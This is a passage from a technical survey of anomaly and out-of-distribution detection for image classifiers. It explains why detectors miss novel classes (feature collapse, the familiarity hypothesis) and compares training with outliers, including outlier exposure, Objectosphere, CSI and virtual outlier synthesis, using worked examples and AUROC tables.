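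DUO's design uses no real anomalies. The method selects the hidden layer whose sensitivity best separates normal images from rotated and upside-down copies of them. These copies stand in for anomalies, so this choice relies on a modest assumption about what lies outside the data.

Javid and colleagues compared it with twelve other detectors, all based on likelihoods or diffusion models, on every pairing of four image sets. The table shows AUROCs for some of the pairs. EigenScore, the strongest of the twelve, estimates the uncertainty at the denoiser's output.

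| Normal images | Anomalies | Graham and colleagues' method | DiffPath | EigenScore | DUO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.554 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.642 | 0.885 | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.475 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.887 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
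| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.328 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | | 0.817 | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

DUO has the best average and takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.5 seconds for EigenScore. Its inventors produced all of these results, including the reruns of the other methods. DUO is barely better than guessing when the normal data are CIFAR-100 photographs and the anomalies are celebrity faces, even though faces differ obviously from those photographs and DiffPath detects them with an AUROC of 0.887. Averaging two signals can't help much if neither separates the anomalies from the normal data, and Javid and colleagues' analysis gives a limit on how well any weighting can do in that case.

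Their measurements inside the network show why they avoided its output. When the anomalies were house numbers, sensitivity in the best hidden layers was clearly higher than for normal images. The denoiser's later layers removed this difference, so sensitivity at the output was about the same as for normal images or lower.

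## How a representation trained only on the data can hide an anomaly

Like Javid and colleagues' denoiser, a classifier can lose the differences between normal images and anomalies before its output, because it only has to predict a class. The third premise is that training on normal data alone doesn't reward a network for keeping features that appear only in anomalies. Experiments have tested how much of this information an ordinary classifier loses and whether the loss explains why detectors fail.

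### What a classifier is free to discard

Feature collapse occurs when an encoder maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features. If an encoder E gives a known insect x and an unknown insect x′ identical features, so that E(x) = E(x′), no score computed from those features can separate them. Even partial collapse limits the AUROC. If half the unknown insects have the same feature distribution as the known ones, and the other half lie in a separate region of feature space, the best possible score ranks the separate half correctly but does no better than chance on the overlapping half. Its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

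A classification loss permits collapse because identifying a class takes very little information. Six yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of 54 taxa, since 2⁶ = 64. An encoder that mapped every image to one of 54 points could therefore reach as low a training loss as any other, but it would also map every unknown insect and every leaf to one of those points. The loss doesn't require this collapse, since an encoder that kept every detail of the image could do just as well.

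Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on only three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Telling those classes apart doesn't require the features that separate cats from dogs, and the network's features for the two animals largely overlapped. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

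Computing the logits can discard still more information. The insect classifier computes 54 logits as weighted sums of 1,024 features, so z can move in at least 1,024 − 54 = 970 independent directions without changing any logit. If an unknown insect differs from a known one only in those directions, the encoder has kept the difference, but a score based on logits can't detect it. A low AUROC therefore doesn't show whether the encoder lost the information or the score failed to use it.

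### How much a labelled detector can recover

Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, measured the two losses separately. Garrepalli trained a classifier on six CIFAR-10 classes, treated the other four as unknown, and used the classifier's highest logit to detect images from them. Garrepalli then trained a second detector on the same features, using labels that marked which images came from unknown classes. This detector is called an oracle because a real detector wouldn't have those labels. Finally, Garrepalli trained the network itself on all ten classes and fitted an oracle to its features. A similar experiment on CIFAR-100 used 80 known and 20 unknown classes.

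| Detector | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest logit, ordinary features | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Oracle, ordinary features | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| Oracle, features trained on all classes | 0.987 | 0.809 |

On CIFAR-10, better scoring of the ordinary features raises the AUROC by 0.129, and better features raise it by another 0.082. On CIFAR-100, the gains are 0.072 and 0.020. Scoring therefore accounts for more of the shortfall than the representation does on both data sets. On CIFAR-100, most of the shortfall remains even with both oracles. Garrepalli's networks classified only about 56% of the known CIFAR-100 images correctly, so they may not have learned the classes well enough.

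The gap between 0.905 and 0.987 may overstate the loss from the representation. According to Garrepalli's description, the network trained on all classes was also trained on the test images, which could inflate the 0.987. The oracle was a random forest, which takes a vote among 1,000 decision trees, and a better detector might raise the 0.905 by using information in the ordinary features that the forest missed.

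The loss from scoring is harder to interpret, because the oracle learned from examples of the same unknown classes it was tested on. As the learnability results showed, the best ranking depends on what the anomalies are. Part of the 0.129 therefore comes from lacking information about the anomalies, and a better score trained only on normal data couldn't recover it.

Garrepalli also trained a hybrid network, which had to reconstruct each image as well as classify it. With this network's features, the CIFAR-10 oracle reached 0.983, but detection using the highest logit improved only from 0.776 to 0.787. Reconstruction seems to have preserved information that the highest logit did not reflect. Dietterich, who presented this work in his 2021 lecture, warned that the balance between the two training goals had been set using labelled test data, so the hybrid results may be too optimistic.

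General-purpose anomaly detectors did not find the missing information either. Isolation forests, which work well on hand-made features, had an AUROC of 0.593 on the CIFAR-10 classifier's features. The local outlier factor, which compares a point's distance from its neighbours with their distances from each other, scored 0.443, worse than guessing. Both did better on features from a network trained to make distances meaningful by placing images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. Isolation forests scored 0.679 on these features, and the local outlier factor scored 0.660.

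### When every training image comes from one domain

A classifier trained only on microscope slides of colon tissue doesn't need the information that distinguishes slides from other images. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that such a classifier inevitably discards this information and therefore fails to reject images as different from slides as handwritten digits.

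Their proof uses mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. They assume that training minimizes

I(x; z) − β × I(z; y),

where y is the class label. The first term charges for all information that the features z keep about the image x, and the second rewards information about the class, with β setting the balance. Yang and colleagues divide the image into class features and domain features, and assume that the two are independent. If every training image is a slide, information about the domain features adds to the first term without improving the second. The features that minimize the loss while preserving all information about the class therefore contain no information about the domain.

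The proof doesn't show that real classifiers must collapse. Their usual loss doesn't explicitly penalize extra information, and Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not happen in practice. Mutual information is also an average over a distribution, so a feature that is zero on every training slide but responds to pen strokes carries no information about the training images. It would add no penalty even under the assumed loss. The proof explains why training wouldn't favor such a feature, but it doesn't rule one out.

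Their experiments used 11 sets of images, each from one domain, including colon slides, satellite photographs and playing cards. For each set, they withheld a third of the classes, trained on the rest, and tested detectors on the withheld classes and on images from other domains. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of the normal images and measured the share of anomalies it also accepted. The table gives these shares for a network trained first on ImageNet and then on each set. The averages leave out a set of rock photographs with some extreme outliers.

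| Anomaly score | Colon, withheld classes | Colon, other domains | Average, withheld classes | Average, other domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest softmax probability | 59.1% | 53.0% | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Distance to near neighbours | 40.0% | 13.2% | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 40.8% | 12.5% | 59.9% | 16.2% |

With colon slides as the normal data, the softmax score missed 53% of images from other domains. (The abstract gives this figure for handwritten digits, but the detailed results give 38.2% for digits and 53.0% as the average over eight image sets.) A score based on distances to near neighbours in the same network's features missed only 13.2%. The features must therefore have contained much of the information about the domain, so the 53% miss rate was due largely to the score. Yang and colleagues note that they don't measure the mutual information directly,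 and that a detector can perform poorly even when the features contain plenty of it.

The features still show signs of having lost some information. Near-neighbour distances missed 32.9% of images from other domains when the network was trained from scratch and 25.8% when it started from ImageNet training, although the two networks also used different losses. A pretrained encoder with no further training missed only 0.9%.

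However, that encoder did worse on withheld classes, missing 79.7% of them. Those classes share a domain with the training images, just as an unknown mayfly species shares one with known species photographed by the same laboratory camera. Preserving domain features would help an ecologist reject leaves and trash, but not unknown species.

### The familiarity hypothesis

If the features are only partly suited to detecting new classes, it's surprising that a score as simple as the highest logit works as well as it does. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that the detector responds to the absence of familiar features, so it doesn't need features for what is new. Many features in a classifier respond to a particular pattern, such as a leg joint or a type of wing. A known insect activates many of the features that count towards its class. An unknown insect activates fewer, so its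 highest logit is lower.

Dietterich and Guyer found this pattern in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Images from those classes activated about ten features above 1, while images from the other four classes activated about six. Other researchers had noticed that novel images tend to have shorter feature vectors. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) therefore recommends using the highest logit instead of the highest softmax probability. Softmax discards much of the information about length. For example, halving the length of z changes logits of 12, 6 and 0 to 6, 3 and 0. This halves the highest logit but only lowers the highest softmax probability from 0.998 to 0.950.

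This kind of detector can miss an elephant with wings. Suppose a classifier is trained only on land mammals, and its elephant logit adds 3 for a trunk, 2 for large ears and 1 for grey skin. An ordinary elephant scores 6. A winged elephant also scores 6, because no animal in the training data has wings and the network never learned a feature for them. An ordinary elephant photographed from behind, with its trunk and most of its ears hidden, might score 2, so the detector would flag it while accepting the winged elephant.

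Adding birds to the known classes gives the network a reason to learn a feature for wings, but this may not solve the problem. Suppose the wings activate this feature at 4, and its weight is 1 for bird and −0.25 for elephant. The winged elephant's logit is then 6 − 1 = 5 for elephant and at most about 4 for bird, so its highest logit is still far above that of the elephant seen from behind. The features now contain evidence of the anomaly, a trunk together with wings, but the highest logit doesn't measure how unusual that combination is.

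*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that detectors built on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose novel features the pretrained encoder doesn't capture well. Dietterich and Guyer expect the same failure when a photograph contains both a familiar object and a novel one, since the familiar object keeps the logit high. They suggest locating each object and scoring it separately. That would help with a known mayfly next to an unknown beetle, but not with the elephant, whose familiar and novel parts belong to one animal.

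They also compare the network to kittens in a 1970 experiment by Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper. Kittens that had seen only vertical or only horizontal lines later ignored a rod held in the other orientation. The comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a visual system may fail to represent variation it never encountered while developing.

### What happens when the object is blurred

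To test the hypothesis, Dietterich and Guyer needed to know which features responded to an object and which to its background, so they used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in which people have marked the outline of each object. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and dogs, and held out seven others, including cats and cars, as novel classes. Because PASCAL VOC was small, they added about 295,000 ImageNet images of matching objects to the training data.

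They then blurred each object heavily, left the background sharp, and recorded how every feature changed. They called a feature a presence feature if blurring the objects in a class lowered its average activation by more than 0.02, and an absence feature if blurring raised it by more than 0.02. Each kind can have a positive or a negative weight in the logit for a class, which gives four types. The last column of the table shows how much each type lowered the logit of the most anomalous novel image, compared with an average image of the class.

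| Feature type | Activation when the object is blurred | Weight | Logit when the object is blurred | Drop for the most anomalous image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | Falls | 6.23 |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | Falls | 1.11 |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | Rises | 0.13 |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | Rises | 0.05 |

The hypothesis predicts that a novel object will act much like a blurred one, so most of the drop should come from positive presence and negative absence features. For this image, positive presence features alone account for 83% of the drop. They also explain nearly all the variation in anomaly scores across the 857 novel images.

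This result follows partly from how the score is defined. A class's logit is high mainly because of features with positive weights, so a large drop usually has to come from them. The small role of negative presence features is more informative. A strange object could have lowered the logit by strongly activating features that count against the class, as the elephant's wings did in the example with birds, but this hardly happened in the most anomalous image. The experiment can only measure features that the network has, so it can't show how much novel detail the network failed to represent.

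Blurring also provided a test of false alarms. The classifier separated sharp images of known objects from sharp images of novel ones with an AUROC of 0.671. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred only the known objects, this fell to 0.540, so the detector could barely tell them from the novel ones. Many other detectors would probably also score a blurred object as unusual, so the result agrees with the familiarity hypothesis but doesn't favor it over other explanations. The confusion matters in practice because a hidden object needs to be photographed again, whereas an unknown species needs to be examined by an entomologist.

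### Highest logit and Mahalanobis distance

The hypothesis also predicts that the highest logit should beat Mahalanobis distance. For a class with average features μₖ, the squared distance is

(z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ),

where Σ describes how features vary and move together within classes. If the features are uncorrelated, this is simply the sum of each feature's squared deviation from the class average, divided by that feature's variance. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class. The method usually estimates one Σ for all classes, so it gives a feature the same importance for elephants as for birds. A classifier learns separate weights for each class.

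Dietterich and Guyer compared the scores on new classes from the same data set, where differences in image collection couldn't give the anomalies away. The figures are AUROCs:

| Data set | Known and novel classes | Highest logit | Highest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 and 4 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 and 10 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
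| ImageNette | 6 and 4 | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easier classes | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder classes | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

The highest logit performs best every time. Its 0.883 on CIFAR-10 is much higher than Garrepalli's 0.776 and close to the 0.905 of that study's oracle. The two studies used different networks, so the performance lost in scoring depends on more than the data set.

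The distances may be poor partly because they add up too many irrelevant features. Suppose the encoder has 1,024 independent features, including one for wings. If the wing feature has a variance of 2 when averaged over classes, an activation of 4 adds 4²/2 = 8 to the winged elephant's squared distance. But the other 1,023 features contribute about 1,023 in total for a normal image, give or take 45, so adding 8 barely changes the ranking, and the AUROC would be about 0.55. If Σ described only elephants, the wing feature would hardly ever move from zero. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same activation would add 4²/0.1² = 1,600, and the wings would stand out clearly.

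Li and colleagues found evidence of this dilution in four networks trained on ImageNet. They used examples of the anomalies to choose how many directions in feature space to keep, and this raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of anomalies made detection worse on others, so normal data alone can't determine which directions to keep.

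Making the distance fit the normal data better doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of an ImageNet classifier, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with one that treats all directions alike. Anomaly detection improved as the model's fit to the normal data got worse. Dividing by small variances would make the elephant's wings stand out, but in these features it apparently amplified irrelevant differences more than useful ones.

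Mahalanobis distance can still be a reasonable choice. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it was the best of the standard scores at rejecting other domains, and on withheld classes its average AUROC was 0.784, about the same as the softmax score's 0.783. Those networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have made distances between their features more meaningful. The comparison on CIFAR-10 supports the familiarity hypothesis but doesn't show that distance scores must fail on new classes.

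### Adding classes that nobody needs to detect

If detectors flag anomalies because familiar features are missing, learning more specific features should help them. To test this, Dietterich and Guyer chose ten known and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100. They trained one network on the ten known classes and another on those ten plus the remaining 80, leaving the novel classes out of both. For both networks, the anomaly score used only the logits of the ten known classes, so the extra 80 could affect it only through the learned features.

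The extra classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. They also made the features more specialised. In the network trained on ten classes, most features were active on 30% to 50% of known images, and none on fewer than 20%. With 90 classes, many features were active much less often, five of them on at most 2% of the images.

This is good evidence that training on more than the known classes can improve a detector. It doesn't show why, because the second network was trained on nine times as many classes and probably became better at recognising images in general. The method trains the network to recognise the outside classes, unlike outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on outside images.

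The extra classes hardly helped Mahalanobis distance, whose AUROC rose only from 0.540 to 0.588, far below the highest logit's 0.886. If training on the 80 classes had led the network to represent novel objects in a separate region, a distance score would probably have improved much more. Images of novel classes also still activated fewer features than images of known ones. The extra classes therefore seem to have improved the network's representation of known objects more than its representation of unknown ones.

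That explanation isn't certain, because novel objects might have moved to a region of their own along a few directions that Mahalanobis distance obscured by combining them with hundreds of others. An oracle detector fitted to both networks' features could distinguish the two explanations. If its AUROC rose as much as the highest logit's did, the extra classes would have made the representation more informative, but the distance score didn't use that information. In either case, the 0.886 alone doesn't show that the network has learned to represent open space, which Dietterich had hoped simulated anomalies would make it do.

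Having more known classes can also make anomalies harder to detect. Garrepalli suggests that with more known classes, a novel object is more likely to share features with at least one of them. This may partly explain why detection was harder with 80 known CIFAR-100 classes than with six from CIFAR-10. Dietterich and Guyer avoided this effect by ignoring the 80 extra logits. Similarly, a bird classifier might learn better features if it also trained on mammals, but if it accepted every mammal as normal, novel animals would be more likely to resemble a known class.

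### Whether classifiers answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues think that choosing a different score would not solve the problem. A classifier's softmax probabilities measure its uncertainty about which known label to give, and distance in feature space measures how unusual the features are. Neither measures whether the input came from another distribution. Li and colleagues conclude that detecting new classes with a classifier trained only on known ones is "fundamentally flawed", and that no small change will fix it.

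In common cases, a classifier's certainty about a label doesn't show whether the image is normal. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give even though the image is normal. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images of novel classes, scores based on logits had AUROCs of about 0.6. A classifier may also be sure of its label for an image it should reject. On close-up photographs of striped textures, these scores did no better than chance. Across 14 ImageNet models, they accepted on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images when their thresholds accepted 95% of normal ones.

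The problem also occurs with text. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy was 96.3%, but thresholds that accepted 95% of normal sentence pairs also accepted at least 92% of the pairs from two other data sets. This is only partly a failure, because one of those data sets, SNLI, uses the same three labels for different sentences. Accepting its pairs may be right if the model can still label them correctly.

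We also can't determine whether an input is anomalous by measuring a classifier's uncertainty about its weights. With more normal data, fewer settings of the weights remain plausible, so this uncertainty shrinks even on unfamiliar inputs, although the extra data doesn't make anomalies any rarer. When Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian final layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as they added training data.

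Li and colleagues also trained an oracle detector for each network, a linear classifier to separate the features of normal and unfamiliar images. They treated its shortfall from a perfect AUROC as error that no score could remove. Even with features from their largest pretrained encoder, this error was more than 5% on a difficult set of novel classes. But a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary through feature space. Dietterich noted that the anomaly information in classifier features isn't easily available to linear models, which is a reason to use a detector like Garrepalli's random forest. The 5% therefore estimates what a linear detector misses, and a more flexible one might recover some of it.

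The better evidence for classifiers comes from their performance on new classes. *Open-Set Recognition* improved an ordinary classifier's accuracy on its known classes and found that it also became better at detecting new ones, eventually matching or beating methods designed for the task. The Open-Insect baseline also detected unknown species well without training on any outside examples. A score that doesn't directly measure whether an input is anomalous can still be useful if it usually agrees with one that does.

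Nobody has fully explained why more accurate classifiers are so often better at detecting anomalies. Dietterich asked why they don't become more specialised and lose their ability to detect novelty. He suggested that large networks might keep this ability by luck, because training stops changing them once the loss is close to zero. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's logit is only −0.001, so training does little to remove features that the task doesn't need. This would explain why unneeded features survive, but not why those features help detect anomalies.

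The choice of known classes probably has a large effect on which anomalies a network can detect. A network can separate airplanes, cats and trucks without learning anything that distinguishes a cat from a dog. To separate 54 similar taxa of stream insects, it has to learn fine details of their bodies, and unknown species are likely to differ in some of the same details. But a classifier still tends to confuse a new category with a very similar known one, and with high confidence, which Lang (2024) calls the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*. The Open-Insect results are consistent with this, since local species were the hardest for the baseline to detect.

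Some recent methods try to combine familiarity with distance. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) compares an animal's distance from the class averages with the classifier's logits. *GHOST* (2025) fits a separate Gaussian to the features of each class and uses it to adjust the logits. Separate Gaussians would help detect the winged elephant only if the encoder had a feature for wings. Adding two scores doesn't reliably improve detection either. When Li and colleagues combined Mahalanobis distance with softmax probabilities, the result was better for some networks on textures but had no clear advantage on new classes.

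A detector can also score well on average but hardly work for some classes. *GHOST* reports that performance varies dramatically from one known class to another. An insect detector with an AUROC of 0.93 might reject nearly every unknown beetle but accept most unknown relatives of one common mayfly. An ecologist could discover this only by testing the detector on species that resemble that mayfly, which requires knowing something about what lies just outside the training data.

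## Training with real, altered and synthetic outliers

A developer who knows something about what lies outside the normal data can use that knowledge in training as well as in testing, by showing the network outliers and training it to respond to them differently. The result depends on which outliers the developer chooses, because random static, as explained earlier, teaches the network very little.

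### How the position of the outliers moves the boundary

Suppose an encoder produces only two features, and the known insects evenly fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The unknown insects lie on a circle of radius 2, but the developer doesn't know this. The developer picks some outliers and trains a detector to separate them from the known insects with as few errors and as wide a margin as possible.

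| Training outliers | Resulting boundary | Known insects flagged | Unknown insects caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle of radius 1.5 | Circle of radius 1.25 | 0% | 100% |
| Circle of radius 5 | Circle of radius 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Circle of radius 0.8 | Circle of radius just under 0.8 | 36% | 100% |
| Cluster at (2, 0) | Line x = 1.5 | 0% | 23% |

With outliers at 1.5, the detector flags everything beyond 1.25, however far away. The outliers have to surround the data closely, but they don't have to resemble the unknown insects.

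Outliers at a distance of 5 are too far away, so the detector accepts every unknown insect. A stricter threshold might help if the score rises steadily with distance, but the training doesn't require it to rise between 1 and 3.

Outliers at 0.8 are too near, because the detector can only flag them by also flagging the 36% of known insects that lie further out. If the outliers have less than 36% of the known insects' weight in the loss, accepting everything gives a lower loss, and the detector learns no boundary.

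If the training outliers are all at (2, 0), a circle of radius 1.5 and the straight line x = 1.5 both separate them from the known insects, and nothing in the training favors the circle. If the anomaly score simply increases to the right, unknown insects on the far left are scored as more normal than any known insect. The AUROC is then exactly 0.5, because the known and unknown insects are both symmetric about the vertical axis.

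### Outlier exposure

The best-known method uses real outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to be unsure about them. If fₖ(x) is the probability that a classifier gives to class k out of K, the loss is

average over normal inputs of −log f_y(x) + λ × average over outliers of −(1/K) Σₖ log fₖ(x′),

where y is the correct class of x. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is lowest when every class gets the same probability. With ten classes, an outlier that gets 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others has a penalty of 4.15, compared with 2.30 for one that gets 0.1 for each.

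We can work out what the best possible classifier does under this loss. Suppose that at some input x the normal data have density p and the outliers have density q, and that a normal x would certainly belong to class y. The loss at x is then −Σₖ wₖ log fₖ, where the weight is p + λq/K for class y and λq/K for every other class. The best probabilities are proportional to these weights, so

f_y(x) = (p + λq/K) / (p + λq).

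With K = 10 and λ = 0.5 (the paper's λ for images), this probability is 0.96 where the outliers are a tenth as dense as the normal data, 0.70 where the densities are equal, and 0.25 where the outliers are ten times as dense. The highest softmax probability is therefore a likelihood ratio score, with the outlier collection as the reference distribution. Because the score depends on relative density, a few trucks among the outliers do little harm to a classifier that must recognise trucks.

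The score still doesn't separate uncertainty about an image's class from uncertainty about whether it is an outlier. A normal image that could equally well belong to either of two classes gets a highest probability of 0.5, and so does an image whose class is unambiguous but which lies where outliers are 2.5 times as dense as normal data.

As Salehi and colleagues point out, somebody has to scrape, curate or download the outliers. For small images, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. For larger images they used ImageNet photographs, and for text they used Wikipedia sentences. They trained already trained classifiers a little longer with the new loss, then tested them on data sets not used in training or tuning. The table gives average AUROCs with the highest softmax probability as the score.

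| Normal data | Without outliers | With outlier exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of object) | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| 20 Newsgroups (messages by topic) | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film reviews) | 0.616 | 0.893 |

On CIFAR-10, a threshold that catches 95% of anomalies had flagged 34.9% of normal images. After outlier exposure it flagged 9.5%.

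The same idea works for density models, which have no classes to be unsure about. There the loss is

max(0, N − log p(x) + log p(x′)),

where N is the number of pixels, x is a normal image and x′ is an outlier. The penalty disappears once the outlier's log density is at least N below that of the normal image. An autoregressive model trained on CIFAR-10 had separated house numbers from photographs with an AUROC of 0.158, which is the reversal described earlier. This training raised the figure to 0.758. For CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the normal data, it rose only from 0.524 to 0.685.

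The results depended heavily on the choice of outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to the normal images, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. For text, detection improved significantly when they processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the normal data, because the network could no longer rely on superficial cues. Giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly worsened detection of images such as noise. So training on outliers near the data doesn't guarantee detection of those further out, although it does in the two-dimensional example.

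### Objectosphere: making outliers short

An alternative is to add one more class for "none of these". Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) argue in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that such a background class forces the features of all outliers into one region, even if some outliers share features with a known class. They also noticed that unfamiliar images tend to have shorter feature vectors than familiar ones, which Dietterich and Guyer later explained by the absence of familiar features. Their Objectosphere loss increases this difference in length.

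The loss starts from the same two terms as outlier exposure, under the name Entropic Open-Set loss. It then adds a multiple of

- max(ξ − ‖z‖, 0)² for a normal image, and
- ‖z‖² for an outlier,

where ‖z‖ is the length of the feature vector and ξ is a minimum length for normal images. With ξ = 50, a normal image of length 30 has a penalty of 400 and one of length 60 has none. If the logits have no constant terms, a feature vector of zero makes them all zero, so every class gets the same probability.

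Outliers therefore end up near the origin, which is also a single region. But an outlier can still activate features of a known class, as long as it does so weakly. In a network for handwritten digits, ordinary training produced feature vectors with an average length of 95 for digits and 32 for unfamiliar characters. With Objectosphere, the averages were 77 and 2.

To compare the methods, Dhamija and colleagues set each one's threshold so that the network accepted 1% of the unfamiliar images as a known class. The table shows how many known images the network still accepted and classified correctly.

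| Known images | Training outliers | Unfamiliar test images | No outliers | Background class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | Handwritten letters | Devanagari characters | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| Digits | Handwritten letters | CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half of the CIFAR-100 class groups | The other half | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% |
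| CIFAR-10 | Half of the CIFAR-100 class groups | House numbers | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% |

The improvement on Devanagari is very large, even though the network had never trained on that script. The gains on photographs are much smaller, and the network was worse at rejecting house numbers when trained with the entropic loss than when trained without outliers. Multiplying the softmax probability by the length of z raised the last two Objectosphere figures to 43.3% and 54.5%.

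Dhamija and colleagues suggest choosing ξ and the weight of the extra term by training with half of the outlier classes and keeping the values that work best on the other half. An ecologist could do the same with a few dozen species from outside the 54 taxa.

### Rotated copies as outliers

If nobody has collected any outliers, the developer can alter the normal images. CSI, a method that Jihoon Tack and colleagues published in 2020, builds on contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give two versions of the same image similar features. For versions a and b of one image, the usual loss is

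−log [ e^(s(a,b)/τ) / (e^(s(a,b)/τ) + Σ e^(s(a,c)/τ)) ],

where s is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over a set of images c that should look different from a.

Ordinary contrastive learning puts only other images in that set, while CSI adds rotated copies of the same image. CSI treats a copy with a mild change, such as a different crop or a change of colour, as the same image, and a copy rotated by a quarter turn as a different one. Suppose τ = 0.5, a and b have a similarity of 0.9, and the only c is a rotated copy. If the copy also has a similarity of 0.9 to a, the loss is 0.69. If its similarity is −0.5, the loss is 0.06. CSI also trains the network to identify an image's rotation. At test time, an image looks normal if its feature vector is long and points in nearly the same direction as that of some training image.

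This makes the encoder more likely to keep information that a class label doesn't require. To tell an upright horse from one on its side, the network has to represent where the legs are, and an anomaly may have nothing where the legs should be.

A rotated image does not work well as an artificial anomaly when the normal data have no natural orientation. A mayfly lying in a tray under a camera can point in any direction, so a rotated photograph of it is another normal photograph. Training then requires the encoder to separate two identical distributions. If it succeeds, it is probably detecting traces of the camera or the lighting. Handwritten digits have a similar problem, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

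Rotation also leaves colours and textures unchanged, so it doesn't teach the encoder to notice a strange colour or a fine crack. The changes that CSI trains the encoder to ignore can do more harm. An encoder that gives an image the same features before and after a change of colour can't use colour to detect anything. If the unknown species differs from a known one only by a red stripe, this training causes a feature collapse that makes the two species indistinguishable.

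CSI has not reliably improved detection outside the setting it was designed for. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) reports a comparison on object detection in which CSI had an AUROC of 0.818 on one set of unfamiliar objects and 0.830 on another. The energy score of an ordinary network, trained without altered images, had 0.837 and 0.830 on the same sets.

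### Generated images at the edge of the data

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, pairs a generator that produces images with a discriminator trained to distinguish them from real ones. In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues trained a GAN alongside a classifier. As in outlier exposure, the classifier was trained to have low confidence on the outliers, which here were the generated images. The generator was trained to produce images that the discriminator would label as real but on which the classifier had low confidence, which should put them at the edge of the data.

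The two demands conflict. A perfect generator would produce normal images, and training on them as outliers would make the classifier less confident on its own training data. But if the generated images have obvious flaws, the classifier could learn to detect only those flaws.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with Lee's code. On CIFAR-10, the GAN raised the AUROC from 0.881 to 0.896, and further training with real outliers raised it to 0.972. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 0.672 to 0.693 with the GAN, then to 0.779 with real outliers. The comparison slightly disadvantages the GAN, because Lee and colleagues had tuned a separate network for each kind of anomaly, using samples of that kind, while Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings throughout. But a developer who doesn't know what the anomalies will be can't do that tuning.

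### Virtual outliers in feature space

Producing a realistic image is hard, while producing a vector of 128 numbers is easy. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), from a 2022 paper by Xuefeng Du and colleagues, therefore skips the image and generates outliers directly in feature space. During training it repeats these steps:

1. Collect recent feature vectors for each class and fit a Gaussian to them.
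2. Draw many vectors from each Gaussian and keep only the least likely ones. These are the virtual outliers.
3. Compute the energy of the real features and of the virtual outliers from the classifier's logits.
4. Use a small learned function φ to turn each energy into a probability P that the vector is normal, and add −log P for real features and −log(1 − P) for virtual outliers to the classification loss.

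As described earlier, a classification loss alone doesn't determine a classifier's energies. Step 4 of VOS addresses this by adding a loss that depends on those energies, at least at the points VOS samples.

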